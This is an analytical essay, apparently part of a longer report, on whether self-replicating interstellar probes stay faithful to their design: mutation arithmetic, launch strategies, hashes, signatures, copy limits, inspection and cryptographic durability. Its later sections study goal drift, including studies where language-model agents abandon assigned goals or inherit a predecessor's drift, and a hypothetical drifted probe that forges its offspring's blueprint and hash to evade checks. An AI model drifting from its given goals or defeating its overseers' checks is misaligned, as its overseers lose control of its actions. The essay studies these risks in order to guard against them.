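Writers disagree about mutation partly because they assume very different numbers of copies. Ellery says that Sagan and Newman were alarmed by unrestrained probes, which would number about 10⁴⁷ within 150 generations. He expects a controlled lineage to settle the galaxy in 23 generations, with very roughly one probe per star. An error rate that would be harmless across that many copies would be far too high for 10⁴⁷.

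### One clean probe or a clean galaxy

Let e be the chance that a copy acquires a lasting error, meaning one that gets past every check and passes to the copy's descendants. A probe n generations from the seed has a clean ancestry with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ,

which is roughly 1 − en when en is small. But a launcher who wants no mutation anywhere should look at the total number of copies, N. The expected number of mutations in the whole lineage is eN, however those copies are arranged.

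In the 2022 paper, Ellery assumes that every probe builds two offspring in each round and keeps copying, so the population triples each round. The arithmetic is simpler if each probe instead builds three offspring and stops, which gives the same growth. After 23 generations, the newest generation contains about 94 billion probes, and the lineage has made 141 billion copies.

Suppose e is one in a billion. Any particular probe in the newest generation then has about a 1 in 43 million chance of having a mutation in its ancestry. But about 141 mutations occur in total, and on average some 2,200 of the newest probes carry one.

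Each generation contributes equally to that average, because early mutations are rarer but have more descendants. The chance of a mutation in the tenth generation is only about 1 in 17,000, but it would leave 1.6 million carriers in the 23rd. This is a reason to concentrate checking at the start. The first ten generations contain only about 89,000 probes, so spending far more time checking each one would add little delay overall.

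If mutants stay in their own branches, the launcher loses about one star in 43 million, which hardly matters. But if a single mutant can displace the originals, as in the model by Chen and colleagues, the launcher needs zero mutations. The expected number of mutations is below 0.01 only if e is below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. If errors are independent, the spacecraft code described earlier would easily meet this limit, failing about once in 2,000 trillion copies.

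Ellery and Eiben used similar reasoning to reach their target of one wrong bit in 10¹⁵, dividing the one-in-a-billion error rate that space systems routinely achieve by their population limit of a million machines. They didn't account for the length of the blueprint. Keeping the expected total of wrong bits below 0.01 across 141 billion copies of Freitas's blueprint requires an error rate of about 8 × 10⁻²⁷ per bit.

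Wiley's comparison between probes and human cells has a similar weakness. In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, Nicholson and Forgan (2013) object that a probe probably has many parts comparable to cells, as well as complex software. If each probe had 100,000 such parts, settling the galaxy would involve as many copying events as occur in a human lifetime, and Wiley's hundred-thousandfold margin would disappear.

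### Where 23 generations of probes would go

A population can triple 23 times only if every probe finds three unclaimed stars, but a probe in the middle of a settled region has none nearby. Ellery puts the local density at 0.004 stars per cubic light year and has the first probes travel 10 light years, flying for 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light. After eight hops of that length, about 8,600 stars are within reach, but the tripling has produced 9,840 probes. By the 23rd round, there would be 94 billion new probes and only about 200,000 stars for them to settle.

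Ellery recognizes that expansion slows once probes occupy the local stars, and estimates the total time from how long a probe needs to cross the galaxy. But distance also limits the number of generations. If each probe has b offspring and can fly at most h light years, a lineage that must produce N probes and cover a distance D needs roughly

ln N / ln b generations to make enough probes, and at least D/h to get them there.

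Settlement needs enough generations both to produce the probes and to cover the distance, so the larger of these two numbers sets the minimum. Having more offspring per probe reduces only the first number. With 1,000 offspring each, four generations would produce a trillion probes. To cover 50,000 light years in 23 generations, the hops would have to average nearly 2,200 light years, and each would take about 22,000 years at Ellery's speed. With hops of 5 light years, the same distance takes 10,000 generations, however many offspring each probe has.

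With short hops, more probes inherit each mutation, even if the number of copies, and so the expected number of new mutations, stays the same. If the lineage again makes 141 billion copies with e at one in a billion, but spreads in 5-light-year hops from the centre of a flat, evenly filled disc, about 940,000 probes would carry a mutation, compared with a few thousand in the 23-generation plan. Nicholson and Forgan simulated probes that fly to the nearest unvisited star, but assumed that every copy was perfect.

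Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, proposes something in between. The first hops would be only 10 to 20 light years, because resources at home may limit the number of probes. Later hops would be up to 100 light years. Barlow estimates that exploring the galaxy this way would take about 1,000 generations and 400 billion self-copying factories.

Barlow also suggests making fewer full copies. After the first million or so star systems, each factory would send out about ten full probes to continue the expansion, and would send the other nearby stars simple explorers that cannot copy themselves. This would cut the number of full copies about a thousandfold. With e at one in a billion, the expected number of mutations would fall from 400 to 0.4. However, the lineage would be just as many generations deep, and the plan is better suited to exploring the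 galaxy than to settling it.

### Launching directly

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how one civilization could settle every galaxy within reach while skipping almost all of these generations. The civilization takes Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm powers launchers that fire probes straight at each target galaxy. On arrival, a replicator builds its own swarm and sends probes to every star in that galaxy almost simultaneously.

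They estimate that this would reach nearly every star in "two or three generations of replicators". In the most extreme version, at most two steps separate any colony from the original civilization. They argue that this leaves far less opportunity for the selection Hanson describes and makes the project easier to control from the centre.

The table compares the plans, with e set at one in a million to make the differences easy to see. The last column gives the loss of hardware quality per generation that would bring a lineage down to 10 per cent by the end, the level at which copying stops in Kowald's example.

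| Plan | Typical hop | Generations | Final probes with a mutation in their ancestry | Loss per generation that ends at 10% quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sandberg | Between galaxies, then direct to each star | 2 | 1 in 500,000 | 68% |
| Ellery | About 2,200 light years | 23 | 1 in 43,000 | 9.5% |
| Barlow | 100 light years | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.23% |
| Short hops | 5 light years | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.023% |

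The launch pattern matters most for hardware, because error-correcting codes cannot repair worn tools. Kowald's lineage, which stops at its 45th generation, would last long enough for a plan that needs 23 generations but not for one that needs 1,000.

Direct launches also limit the spread of data errors, although they still require building a probe for every star. In the 23-generation plan, about 47 billion of the copies make further copies, and any of them could pass on an error. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, only one replicator per galaxy has to make copies. The probes it sends to individual stars can be instructed not to copy themselves, so they pass on no errors unless an error removes that instruction. The launcher can also inspect the factory that builds the seed probes.

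But counting only flights between stars understates the amount of copying. Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator would have to double its mass about 25 times to grow into 1,000 tonnes of mining machinery, and that is about as many rounds of copying as Ellery allows for the whole galaxy. Data errors need not accumulate, since all the new machines can read the same master blueprint. But the machines would still make one another's tools, so hardware faults could build up before the first probe left for another star.

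Armstrong and Sandberg give reliability figures for collisions but no rate for copying errors. A probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would hit a dust particle weighing about 1.5 billionths of a gram with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that about 1 probe in 31 would survive the longest journey, and they would send 40 to each galaxy to "guarantee that one arrives". By their figures, dust would still destroy all 40 about a quarter of the time at the greatest distance, though they think they have overestimated the danger. At half that distance, about seven would survive and could compare blueprints before any made a copy.

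The data also have to survive the flight. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe's contents can remain inert for the whole journey, but an inert probe cannot correct errors in its memory. A lineage that makes many short flights may be exposed to as much radiation in total as a probe on one long flight, but it can repair its blueprint at every stop. A probe on a long flight would need either enough power to make repairs on the way or a storage medium that hardly decays.

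### What long flights cost

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that delivering one 30-gram replicator at 80 per cent of the speed of light would take a 15-tonne fusion probe, most of it fuel for stopping. They would send two probes to each of about 760 million galaxies. The solar swarm could power all these launches in about six hours, which gives the paper its title. At humanity's present power use of about 20 trillion watts, the launches would take more than 4 billion years. With a 500-tonne replicator, close to the weight of Freitas's starter package, even the swarm would need 11,400 years.

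A launcher who wants only the Milky Way needs much less energy. On the same assumptions about fusion rockets, a 30-gram replicator needs a launch mass of only about 100 grams to fly at a tenth of the speed of light and stop at its destination. The swarm could power one such launch to each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars in less than a second, or launch 500-tonne replicators to all of them in about five weeks. These figures don't include spares for probes lost to dust, which is much denser inside a galaxy than between galaxies. Every star would receive a seed probe from home, so no probe would need to build another for a further star.

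Long flights can also be quicker overall, because a lineage that stops less often spends less time building. Suppose copying takes 500 years and probes travel 50,000 light years at a tenth of the speed of light. The journey takes 5.5 million years in hops of 5 light years, 750,000 years in hops of 100 light years, and 500,000 years in a direct flight. If copying takes only 5 years, as Ellery expects, the 5-light-year hops take about 550,000 years, which is only slightly longer than the direct flight.

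So a launcher in a hurry would choose short hops because it lacked resources. Speed alone would not be reason enough, especially if its factories were slow. Direct launches require the launcher to build a vast industry before settling anything. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that dismantling Mercury would take only 31 years, but they assume fully automated mining and manufacturing from the start. A launcher with fewer resources could send a few seed probes much sooner and leave their descendants to build the rest.

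Sending a few probes that cannot copy themselves is not a realistic way to settle a galaxy. In simulations from *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (Cotta and Morales, 2009), eight such probes took about 3 billion years to explore a quarter of the galaxy. Cotta and Morales suggest that many non-copying probes could match the speed of self-copying ones at less risk, but a launcher with few resources could not build that many. Valdes and Freitas, in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, prefer self-copying probes for searches of more than a million stars that extend beyond 1,000 light years and last more than 10,000 years.

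Marinko discusses a compromise that a reader proposed, a factory ship that travels from star to star and builds probes that cannot copy themselves. The ship never copies itself either, so errors cannot pass from one factory to the next. But it spreads more slowly than a self-copying lineage and has to stop when it runs out of the parts it cannot make.

Short hops also bring earlier rewards. A probe at a tenth of the speed of light reaches a star 5 light years away in 50 years, and its report arrives home 5 years later. The launcher can claim that star before a rival does and use its material for further launches, an approach Sandberg finds effective. With direct launches to the whole galaxy, most probes would be on their way before the first reports came back, and all of them would carry any flaw in their shared design.

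A launcher could combine the two patterns by making short hops to gather resources and then launching directly from the new sites. Ten hops of 5 light years, followed by one long flight to each remaining star, would make the lineage only 11 generations deep. Nobody from home would have visited the factories at the launch sites, but all of them would be within 50 light years of home, close enough to send test results back and wait for permission to launch. A launcher racing a close rival might refuse to wait up to a century for the reply.

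## Whether signatures, copy limits and other safeguards would hold

Error-correcting codes repair damage to a blueprint, but they miss some faults, such as a software bug that writes the same wrong bits to every store. Engineers have proposed other safeguards that either stop a probe from using a wrong blueprint or limit what it can do with one. Many of these come from work on self-replicating machines for the Earth or the Moon, where people could intervene if something went wrong.

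### Fingerprints and signatures

A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a block of data. If the data change by accident, the checksum almost certainly changes too. A 64-bit checksum misses about one random error in 18 billion billion. Even if all 141 billion copies in the 23-generation plan arrived damaged, the chance that any would pass the check would be about 1 in 130 million.

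A rival could alter the blueprint and then adjust a few unimportant bytes until the checksum came out right. Protection against forgery requires a cryptographic hash, which turns data of any length into a fingerprint of, say, 256 bits. With a good hash, the best known way to find other data with the blueprint's fingerprint is trial and error, which would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts.

A copying cycle with a hash check would work like this:

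1. Before launch, the launcher calculates the blueprint's hash and stores it in a separate memory on the seed probe.
2. When the probe builds an offspring, it corrects its own blueprint and writes a copy into the offspring's memory, along with the hash.
3. The parent reads the offspring's copy back, recalculates the hash and compares it with the original.
4. If they match, the parent activates the offspring. If they differ, it erases the copy and tries again.
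5. The offspring repeats the check at its destination before it starts to build.

Freitas and Merkle describe a similar use of a checksum as an "activation key". Without the key, construction stops or the machine destroys itself. Because the hash is computed before launch, it also reveals a bug that writes identical errors to every stored copy. Like voting, it doesn't detect flaws in the original design.

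A fixed hash allows only one blueprint forever. A launcher who wants to approve new versions later needs a digital signature, which uses a secret key that the launcher keeps and a public key that every probe carries. In a simple scheme the computer scientist Leslie Lamport devised in the 1970s, the secret key is a list of 256 pairs of random numbers, and the public key is the list of their hashes. To sign a blueprint, the launcher reveals one number from each pair, the first if the corresponding bit of the blueprint's 256-bit hash is 0 and the second if it is 1. A probe hashes the revealed numbers and checks them against the public key. A forger with a different blueprint would need numbers that the launcher never revealed. Each key can safely sign only one blueprint.

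Neither method helps if a rival captures a working factory, since the rival can use it to build probes that carry the rival's own hash or public key. Signatures only stop the launcher's existing probes from accepting someone else's blueprint.

### Blueprints that break instead of changing

A hash check fails if a fault makes the probe carry on when the hashes differ. In guidelines that grew out of a 1999 workshop, the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, recommended a method without this weakness, encrypting the blueprint so that "any replication error will randomize" it. The factory has to decrypt the blueprint before using it, and if even one bit has changed, the result is nonsense. A mutant therefore has no usable blueprint and leaves no descendants.

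Ordinary encryption doesn't necessarily do this. Some common methods combine each bit of data with one bit of a secret stream, so a flipped bit in storage becomes a single flipped bit in the unscrambled blueprint. Others work on blocks of 16 bytes, and an error ruins a block or two but leaves the rest readable. The launcher would need a method that mixes the whole blueprint together. It should also add the error-correcting code after scrambling, so that probes repair the data before unscrambling it. If one copy in a billion still contained an error, the 23-generation plan would lose only about 141 of its 141 billion offspring and produce no mutants.

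Freitas and Merkle also want the design to be brittle. They quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that organisms evolve easily because they are the product of many small changes that each worked, whereas human designs contain precise patterns that small changes tend to break. This is probably true of most of a probe's machinery, but a single error could still change a copying limit from two offspring to three, however brittle everything else is. Yudkowsky suggests auditing a design against probable mutations, but Freitas's blueprint has nine trillion possible single-bit changes and about 4 × 10²⁵ possible pairs, all of which scrambling deals with at once.

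However, scrambling protects only the stored blueprint. The factory works from an unscrambled version, and an error in that version can affect the offspring's machinery even if the parent copies the scrambled version and so passes on a correct blueprint.

### When the checker is faulty

Faults in machinery can sometimes copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle cite a warning from the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix that a badly made robot arm might tend to build arms with the same defect. Yudkowsky compares this to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold without any change to DNA. If the part that checks hashes has such a defect, every later mutation in that branch can pass unnoticed.

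Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how software can carry a hidden fault of this kind. A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a computer runs. Programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old version. Thompson added two tricks to a compiler. The first inserted a secret password whenever the compiler compiled the login program of the Unix operating system. The second inserted both tricks whenever it compiled a compiler. Thompson could then delete the tricks from the source code, and the existing binary would still insert them into each new version. Anyone who inspected the source code of either program would find nothing wrong.

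A probe's blueprint is like source code, and its factory is like the compiler. A factory that builds faulty checkers could keep building them even if every hash matched. Thompson's compiler fault was deliberate and had to recognize two particular programs, and an accident is very unlikely to produce anything so precise. But a saboteur among the launcher's engineers could, and a worn tool might cause a cruder fault, such as a comparison circuit that always reports a match.

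Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposes checking a suspect compiler with a second compiler made by someone else. An inspector uses the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler contains no hidden code, the final binary should match the suspect compiler's binary exactly. Hidden code would show up as a difference unless both compilers contained it.

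A probe could check its software this way. To check its hardware, it would need two sets of tools with different designs, each able to build a checker. Comparing the results would be less conclusive than with software, because two manufactured parts never match exactly and a small fault could fall within the tolerance.

In a rough calculation, checkers prevent almost all mutations. The calculation assumes that one copy in a billion contains an error that gets past the codes, that one in a million has a heritable fault that disables its checker, and that the two faults arise independently. The one-in-a-million rate is a guess. Without checkers, the 23-generation plan produces about 141 mutations. With them, a mutation survives only if the parent's checker is already broken, so the expected number falls to about 0.003. It rises to about 0.9 if the lineage spreads through 10,000 short hops instead,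 because more probes inherit broken checkers.

### Instructions from outside

Freitas and Merkle prefer to leave the blueprint out of the machine. In their "broadcast architecture", a central computer sends instructions to many simple constructors, which carry out each step as it arrives and never store the plan. A cell's nucleus similarly sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes. Freitas and Merkle call the arrangement "inherently safe" because a constructor can do nothing by itself. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, recommends encrypting the instructions as well.

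Over interstellar distances, power and delay are bigger problems than the amount of data. At only about 570 bits a second, a transmitter could send all of Freitas's blueprint in the 500 years it takes to build a probe. But with the same antennas, it would need about 70 million times as much power to reach a probe 50,000 light years away as to reach one at Barnard's Star. If a factory there reported a problem, the answer would arrive 100,000 years later. Relay stations would save power, but a relay that could repeat the instructions on request would still have to store the blueprint.

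The launcher could end all copying by switching off the transmitter. That would be useful if the launcher changed its mind, but a war or a collapse at home would also end the copying.

Broadcasting is more practical within a single star system. One well-protected computer could hold the blueprint and direct thousands of miners and assemblers that have no copy of their own. An error in one robot's memory then could not turn it into an independent replicator, but the central computer would still need all the other safeguards.

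### Counting generations

Human cells in a laboratory divide about 50 times and then stop, partly because the caps on the ends of their chromosomes, called telomeres, shorten with each division. Ellery proposes giving a probe's memory a similar tail of blank cells, one for each generation allowed. To make an offspring, the parent would:

1. physically remove one cell from its own tail;
2. check a second counter, which limits the number of offspring in each round, normally to two;
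3. build a blank memory with an equally short tail;
4. copy the blueprint into it.

Copying ends when the tail runs out, so a tail of 13 cells would limit a lineage to about 1.6 million machines. In Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, Ellery describes a simpler version in which the copier starts one cell further along each time, so every copy loses a cell.

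Ellery proposes making the memory from tiny magnetic rings, which resist radiation and use many of the same materials as electric motors. At the density Ellery quotes for the 1960s, a million bits per cubic metre, Freitas's blueprint would fill 9 million cubic metres, so such memory would suit a counter much better than a complete blueprint.

Ellery acknowledges that the second counter could fail and compares the result to cancer. If the failure let every probe in a branch build three offspring per round instead of two, a 23-cell tail would still stop the branch eventually, but the branch could produce up to 750 times as many probes first. As a last resort, Ellery suggests storing a computer virus that activates when a probe starts a third offspring and wrecks the neural networks that control the probe. The virus would need its own way of counting, or the fault that allowed the third offspring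 could also keep the virus from activating. Chen, Ni and Ong's warning about stop codes that fail halfway applies here too.

A more serious weakness of the tail is that the parent manufactures a new one for each offspring, so a factory that makes tails too long gives its descendants extra generations. Most cancer cells get around their own limit on division in much the same way, with an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres.

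A copy limit high enough for the launcher's probes to settle the galaxy is also high enough for an early mutant to do so. With 5-light-year hops, the tail that counts generations would need about 10,000 cells, and a mutant in the third generation would inherit nearly all of them. The counter can keep a lineage from spreading indefinitely, but it has little influence on which probes settle the galaxy.

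### Withheld supplies

Ellery and Eiben's lunar machines would rely on two supplies that people control, and cutting off either would stop replication. The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so Earth would send salt. Without it, the machines could not make clear glass, silicone plastics or the strong magnets in their motors. A central supply on the Moon would provide tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material near the south pole.

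Ellery and Eiben point out that withholding salt would not work even on Mars, where it is available locally, let alone at another star.

The Foresight guidelines suggest making machines depend on artificial "vitamins" that don't exist in nature. A seed probe could carry a stock of these for its descendants to divide. If each copy needed a millionth of a gram, a stock for 141 billion copies would weigh only 141 kilograms. Unlike Ellery's tail, this limit would hold even if a factory miscounted, as long as no factory could make the vitamin. But a probe that can turn asteroids into computer chips can make almost anything, and the guidelines don't name a substance it couldn't make.

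### Probes that inspect one another

Another approach is to let probes copy themselves only after other probes have examined them. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* suggests recycling any new probe that fails its tests, which would replace natural selection with selection for faithful copies.

Among three inspectors, two can outvote a faulty one if it gives both of them the same report. But suppose inspector A tells B that a probe has passed and tells C that it has failed. When they compare reports, B cannot tell whether A gave two different answers or C is misreporting what A said. In 1982 Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that reaching agreement despite f machines that can give conflicting reports requires at least 3f + 1 machines in total, so tolerating one faulty inspector requires four. If the inspectors sign their messages, three are enough, because C can show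 B exactly what A sent.

Voting works badly among closely related probes. Four offspring of a parent with a faulty measuring tool may all have the same fault and approve one another. The Space Shuttle's designers faced a similar problem. Four of its five flight computers ran the same software, so the fifth ran a separately written program as a backup. Probes would need inspectors from another branch of the lineage, or preferably of a different design.

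Such inspectors may be light years away. A probe could radio them a hash of its blueprint, but a mutant that had kept a copy of the original blueprint could send the correct hash while running a different one. A reliable inspection therefore requires a visit, and the visitor must be able to disable a probe that fails. If the inspector's judgement became faulty, it could start destroying sound probes.

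### How long cryptography lasts

Advances in code-breaking do not weaken a hash as a defence against accidents, because cosmic rays flip bits at random. Such advances matter only for defence against rivals, but a lineage might need that defence for millions of years.

RSA, a widely used signature method, relies on the difficulty of factoring. The public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can forge signatures. The record for publicly factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020, but in September 2026 it rose to 862 bits and then to 896 (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Stephen Weis set the second record using Anthropic's AI model Claude. Two months later, Google DeepMind's AI agents found an easier way to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit keys, according to Kovacs (2026, *Google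 DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Ordinary computers still cannot break 2,048-bit keys, but a large quantum computer could.

Longer keys do not help if the underlying mathematics has a flaw. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that the two companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these weaknesses "have always existed". A launcher who had chosen one of those methods without knowing about the flaw would have sent it out with every probe.

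The weaknesses do not affect the American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group examines a separate, new quantum attack on the mathematical problems behind several of those standards. The attack is far too slow to break the standards at their present size, but the group expects others to improve it.

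People trust signatures mainly because experts have tried and failed to break them, which does not prove they are secure. Such confidence can be wrong. Researchers had built many results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Signatures do not depend on that hypothesis, but they depend on other unproved assumptions. Proving any signature method secure would also settle whether P equals NP, which is still an open question.

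A launcher can reduce the risk by using signatures that depend only on a hash, like Lamport's, or by requiring several signatures that rely on different mathematics. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends combining methods and designing systems so that people can replace a broken method quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to new methods in the first half of 2027, but a replacement sent from home would take 50,000 years to reach probes 50,000 light years away. A rival closer to the probes could send them forged orders first.

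### Updates from home

Signed updates would let a launcher correct a design flaw that nobody noticed before launch. But anyone who stole the secret key could give orders to every probe within reach of a signal. The probes' codes and hashes would then protect the thief's blueprint just as they had protected the original. A later government could also misuse the key without stealing it.

The launcher could divide control of updates among several people. If seven people each held a key and each had a 10 per cent chance of losing it to a thief, requiring five signatures for every update would reduce the thief's chance of success from 10 per cent to about 1 in 5,700. This assumes that the thefts are independent, but a mathematical breakthrough could expose all seven keys at once.

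The launcher could also restrict what an update can do. If signed updates could only stop probes from copying, someone who stole the key could halt the lineage but not redirect it. The launcher could also allow updates for only the first few generations, when design faults are most likely to appear, and then destroy the key. The probes would still have to refuse all updates after that point, because a rival who broke the signature method would not need the key. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most built-in controls.

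### What a launcher in a hurry would keep

Checks on stored data are quick enough to keep even in a race. Even if all other work stopped while each of Freitas's probes read its blueprint twice, the checks would add only about 475 years to a journey of 8.75 million years. Scrambling and generation counters would also add little time.

A launcher in a hurry would be more likely to drop safeguards that make probes wait. An inspector travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 50 years to arrive from a star 5 light years away. Waiting for it would lengthen Freitas's cycle by about 5 per cent, but it would lengthen the cycle Ellery expects, with 5 years of copying and 100 years of flight, by nearly half. Relying on broadcasts from home would make the whole lineage dependent on one transmitter, which a launcher trying to outrun a rival would be unlikely to accept.

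A second, independently designed set of tools would cause little delay after launch, but another team would have to develop and test it before launch, when the pressure to hurry is greatest. Anyone rushing to launch would therefore probably send probes that guard their blueprints very well but have little protection against faults in the machines that read them.

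## Whether goals can change while the data stay intact

A probe's goals could change even if every probe in the lineage carries an exact copy of the original blueprint and its computers run every program correctly. Forethought points out that error correction does not protect against "unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". A probe has to learn about each new star system, and its behaviour depends on what it learns as well as on its program.

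A probe might have a rule to leave living planets alone. Its software scores each planet's atmosphere and treats the planet as living if the score is within 20 points of a standard, which starts at 100, the score of the builders' home world. Because life elsewhere may be different, the software moves the standard a tenth of the way towards the score of each planet it accepts as living. If the probe's telescopes find 14 planets in a row that each score 15 points above the current standard, the standard rises by 1.5 points each time and reaches 121. The probe's rule would then allow it to mine a planet exactly like home, even though no bit has flipped and the program has run as written.

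### What a parent passes on

This kind of drift would matter less if offspring did not inherit it. In von Neumann's scheme, a parent builds its offspring from the blueprint, so the offspring's standard starts at 100 again, whatever the parent had learned. If each probe had a 1 per cent chance of drifting during its life, about 1 per cent of every generation would drift. But if parents also passed on everything they had learned, the share that had drifted would be 21 per cent by the 23rd generation and almost 100 per cent by the thousandth.

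A launcher would have good reason to let parent probes pass on what they learn. A factory may spend centuries finding out how to make good steel from unfamiliar ore, and a lineage that discarded this knowledge at every star would take longer than one that kept it. The obvious compromise is to pass on maps and manufacturing methods but not goals, which works only if a probe's goals are separate from the rest of what it knows.

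A parent that has drifted can also interfere deliberately, because it runs both the factory and the checks on its offspring's blueprint. It can pass on its new goals by writing a different blueprint and storing a matching hash. If one drifted probe in ten did this, about one probe in 1,000 would rewrite its offspring's goals in each generation, and about 63 per cent of probes in the thousandth generation would have at least one such probe among their ancestors.

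### Goals that are mixed with everything else

Forethought describes two ways an AI system might hold its goals. It might store them as an explicit formula that scores possible outcomes, separate from its knowledge of the world. Learning would then improve its predictions without changing the formula, and protecting its goals would mostly mean protecting one file. Or its goals might be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, as values seem to be in humans, the only general intelligence we know well. If a probe's AI worked this way, any new experience might shift its goals a little, and engineers could not single out a part to protect.

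Present AI systems look more like the human case. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values that AI agents act on, gave four widely used models the same dilemmas, both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out. The same model showed very different priorities in the two forms. If its values were in a single file that it read every time, the form of the dilemma should have made little difference.

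Goals can also drift while an AI is working, without any retraining. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a goal and then a long task in which other goals competed with it. All the agents drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period under pressure, partly because they increasingly matched patterns in their own growing record of the task.

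Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Each model managed a simulated investment fund and was told to maximize profit, while messages urged it to favour companies with low emissions. The drift score ran from 0 (all the money in the right stocks) to 1 (all of it in the wrong ones). The newer models stayed at or close to 0 for 30 rounds. Menon and colleagues then had them take over from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, which had already drifted. Several continued its drift, and some went further. Across all the tests, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered.

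Some models identified the right goal but still failed to pursue it. In one version, the older model had been told to put emissions first for a while and then return to profit. Its successors invested new money correctly but kept the stocks it should have sold. In another version, the researchers changed the goal partway through, and two of the models kept following the old one, apparently because so much of their record reflected it. Clearer instructions helped some models, which suggests that part of the apparent drift occurred because they misunderstood the instructions.

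These models date from 2024 and 2025, and each condition had only ten runs, so the results are a poor guide to how often a future AI would drift. But the results do show that drift can pass from one system to the next through a work record. An offspring probe that starts with perfect software and then reads its parent's logs is in much the same position as a model that takes over the fund.

### When the concepts shift

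A goal stored in its own file still has to refer to things in the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers what happens when an agent replaces its model of the world, its ontology, with a better one. Suppose its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The goal is still in memory, but it no longer refers to anything in the agent's model, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

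His solution is to translate the goal. A function φ matches each state s in the new model to the states t that it most resembles in the old one, with a probability for each match. The value of the new state is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t).

To find φ, a program looks for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model is a corridor of four cells and whose goal is to be at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best translation from ten runs matched each new end to the same old end, the new second cell to the old second and the new fourth to the old third, and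 split the new middle cell about equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end keeps its value of 1 and every other cell gets 0, which is surely what the programmer wanted.

The answer is less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. The same translation would then assign a value of 1 to the fourth of the five cells and about a half to the middle cell, changing the goal from "third from the left" to "next to the right-hand end". Both phrases described the same cell in the old corridor, so the stored goal did not determine which one the programmer meant.

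De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It handles only models with a finite list of states and takes too long for large ones. The search also settled on different answers from different starting points, so two probes might translate the same goal differently. He rejects defining goals in terms of the agent's own sensor readings, which would need no translation, because the agent might tamper with the readings instead of changing the world.

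### An instruction to protect people

Suppose the blueprint contains an instruction to protect people and a million examples of people its designers knew. All of them had human ancestors, could talk, could suffer and had a single body. A probe could define a person as anything with one of these properties, or with any combination of them, which makes 15 possible definitions that all fit every example. Adding dogs as examples of non-people would rule out only three, since dogs can suffer and have single bodies but cannot talk and have no human ancestors.

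The remaining 12 definitions give the same answers at home and different ones elsewhere:

| | Has human ancestors | Can talk | Can talk and suffer | Can talk and has one body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human descendants who have given up language** | Person | Not a person | Not a person | Not a person |
| **A talking machine that feels nothing** | Not a person | Person | Not a person | Person |
| **A reef of a million animals that form one mind, which talks and suffers** | Not a person | Person | Person | Not a person |

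Suppose a probe arrives at a moon where such a reef covers the sea floor and the metals the probe needs lie beneath it. The reef's animals communicate by releasing chemicals, and a single thought takes decades, so the probe might never notice that the reef is talking. If it did, it would have to decide whether the reef is one person, a million or none, and whether protecting it means only leaving it alone or also defending it against a rival reef. Probes at different stars could settle these questions differently even though they all had perfect blueprints and matching hashes.

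It is hard to say which of these answers would count as drift. Forethought suggests three signs of it:

- The system's new view contradicts a clear statement of the original goal.
- An earlier version of the system, given a short and faithful summary of the new view, would be confident that it breaks a rule.
- The verdict depends on something that should not matter, such as the order in which the system heard the evidence.

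The original goal doesn't clearly cover reefs, so the probe must rely on the other two signs. An earlier version might well object to a plan to dig up a slow-thinking mind on the grounds that it has no human ancestors. But it might also see nothing wrong, if its designers had never thought about the question either.

Natural selection could then favour some readings over others. A probe that decides the reef is not a person can mine the sea floor and build more offspring. If it passes this decision on to them, narrow definitions of a person will tend to spread, even though the blueprint never mutates.

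### Holding goals steady without help from home

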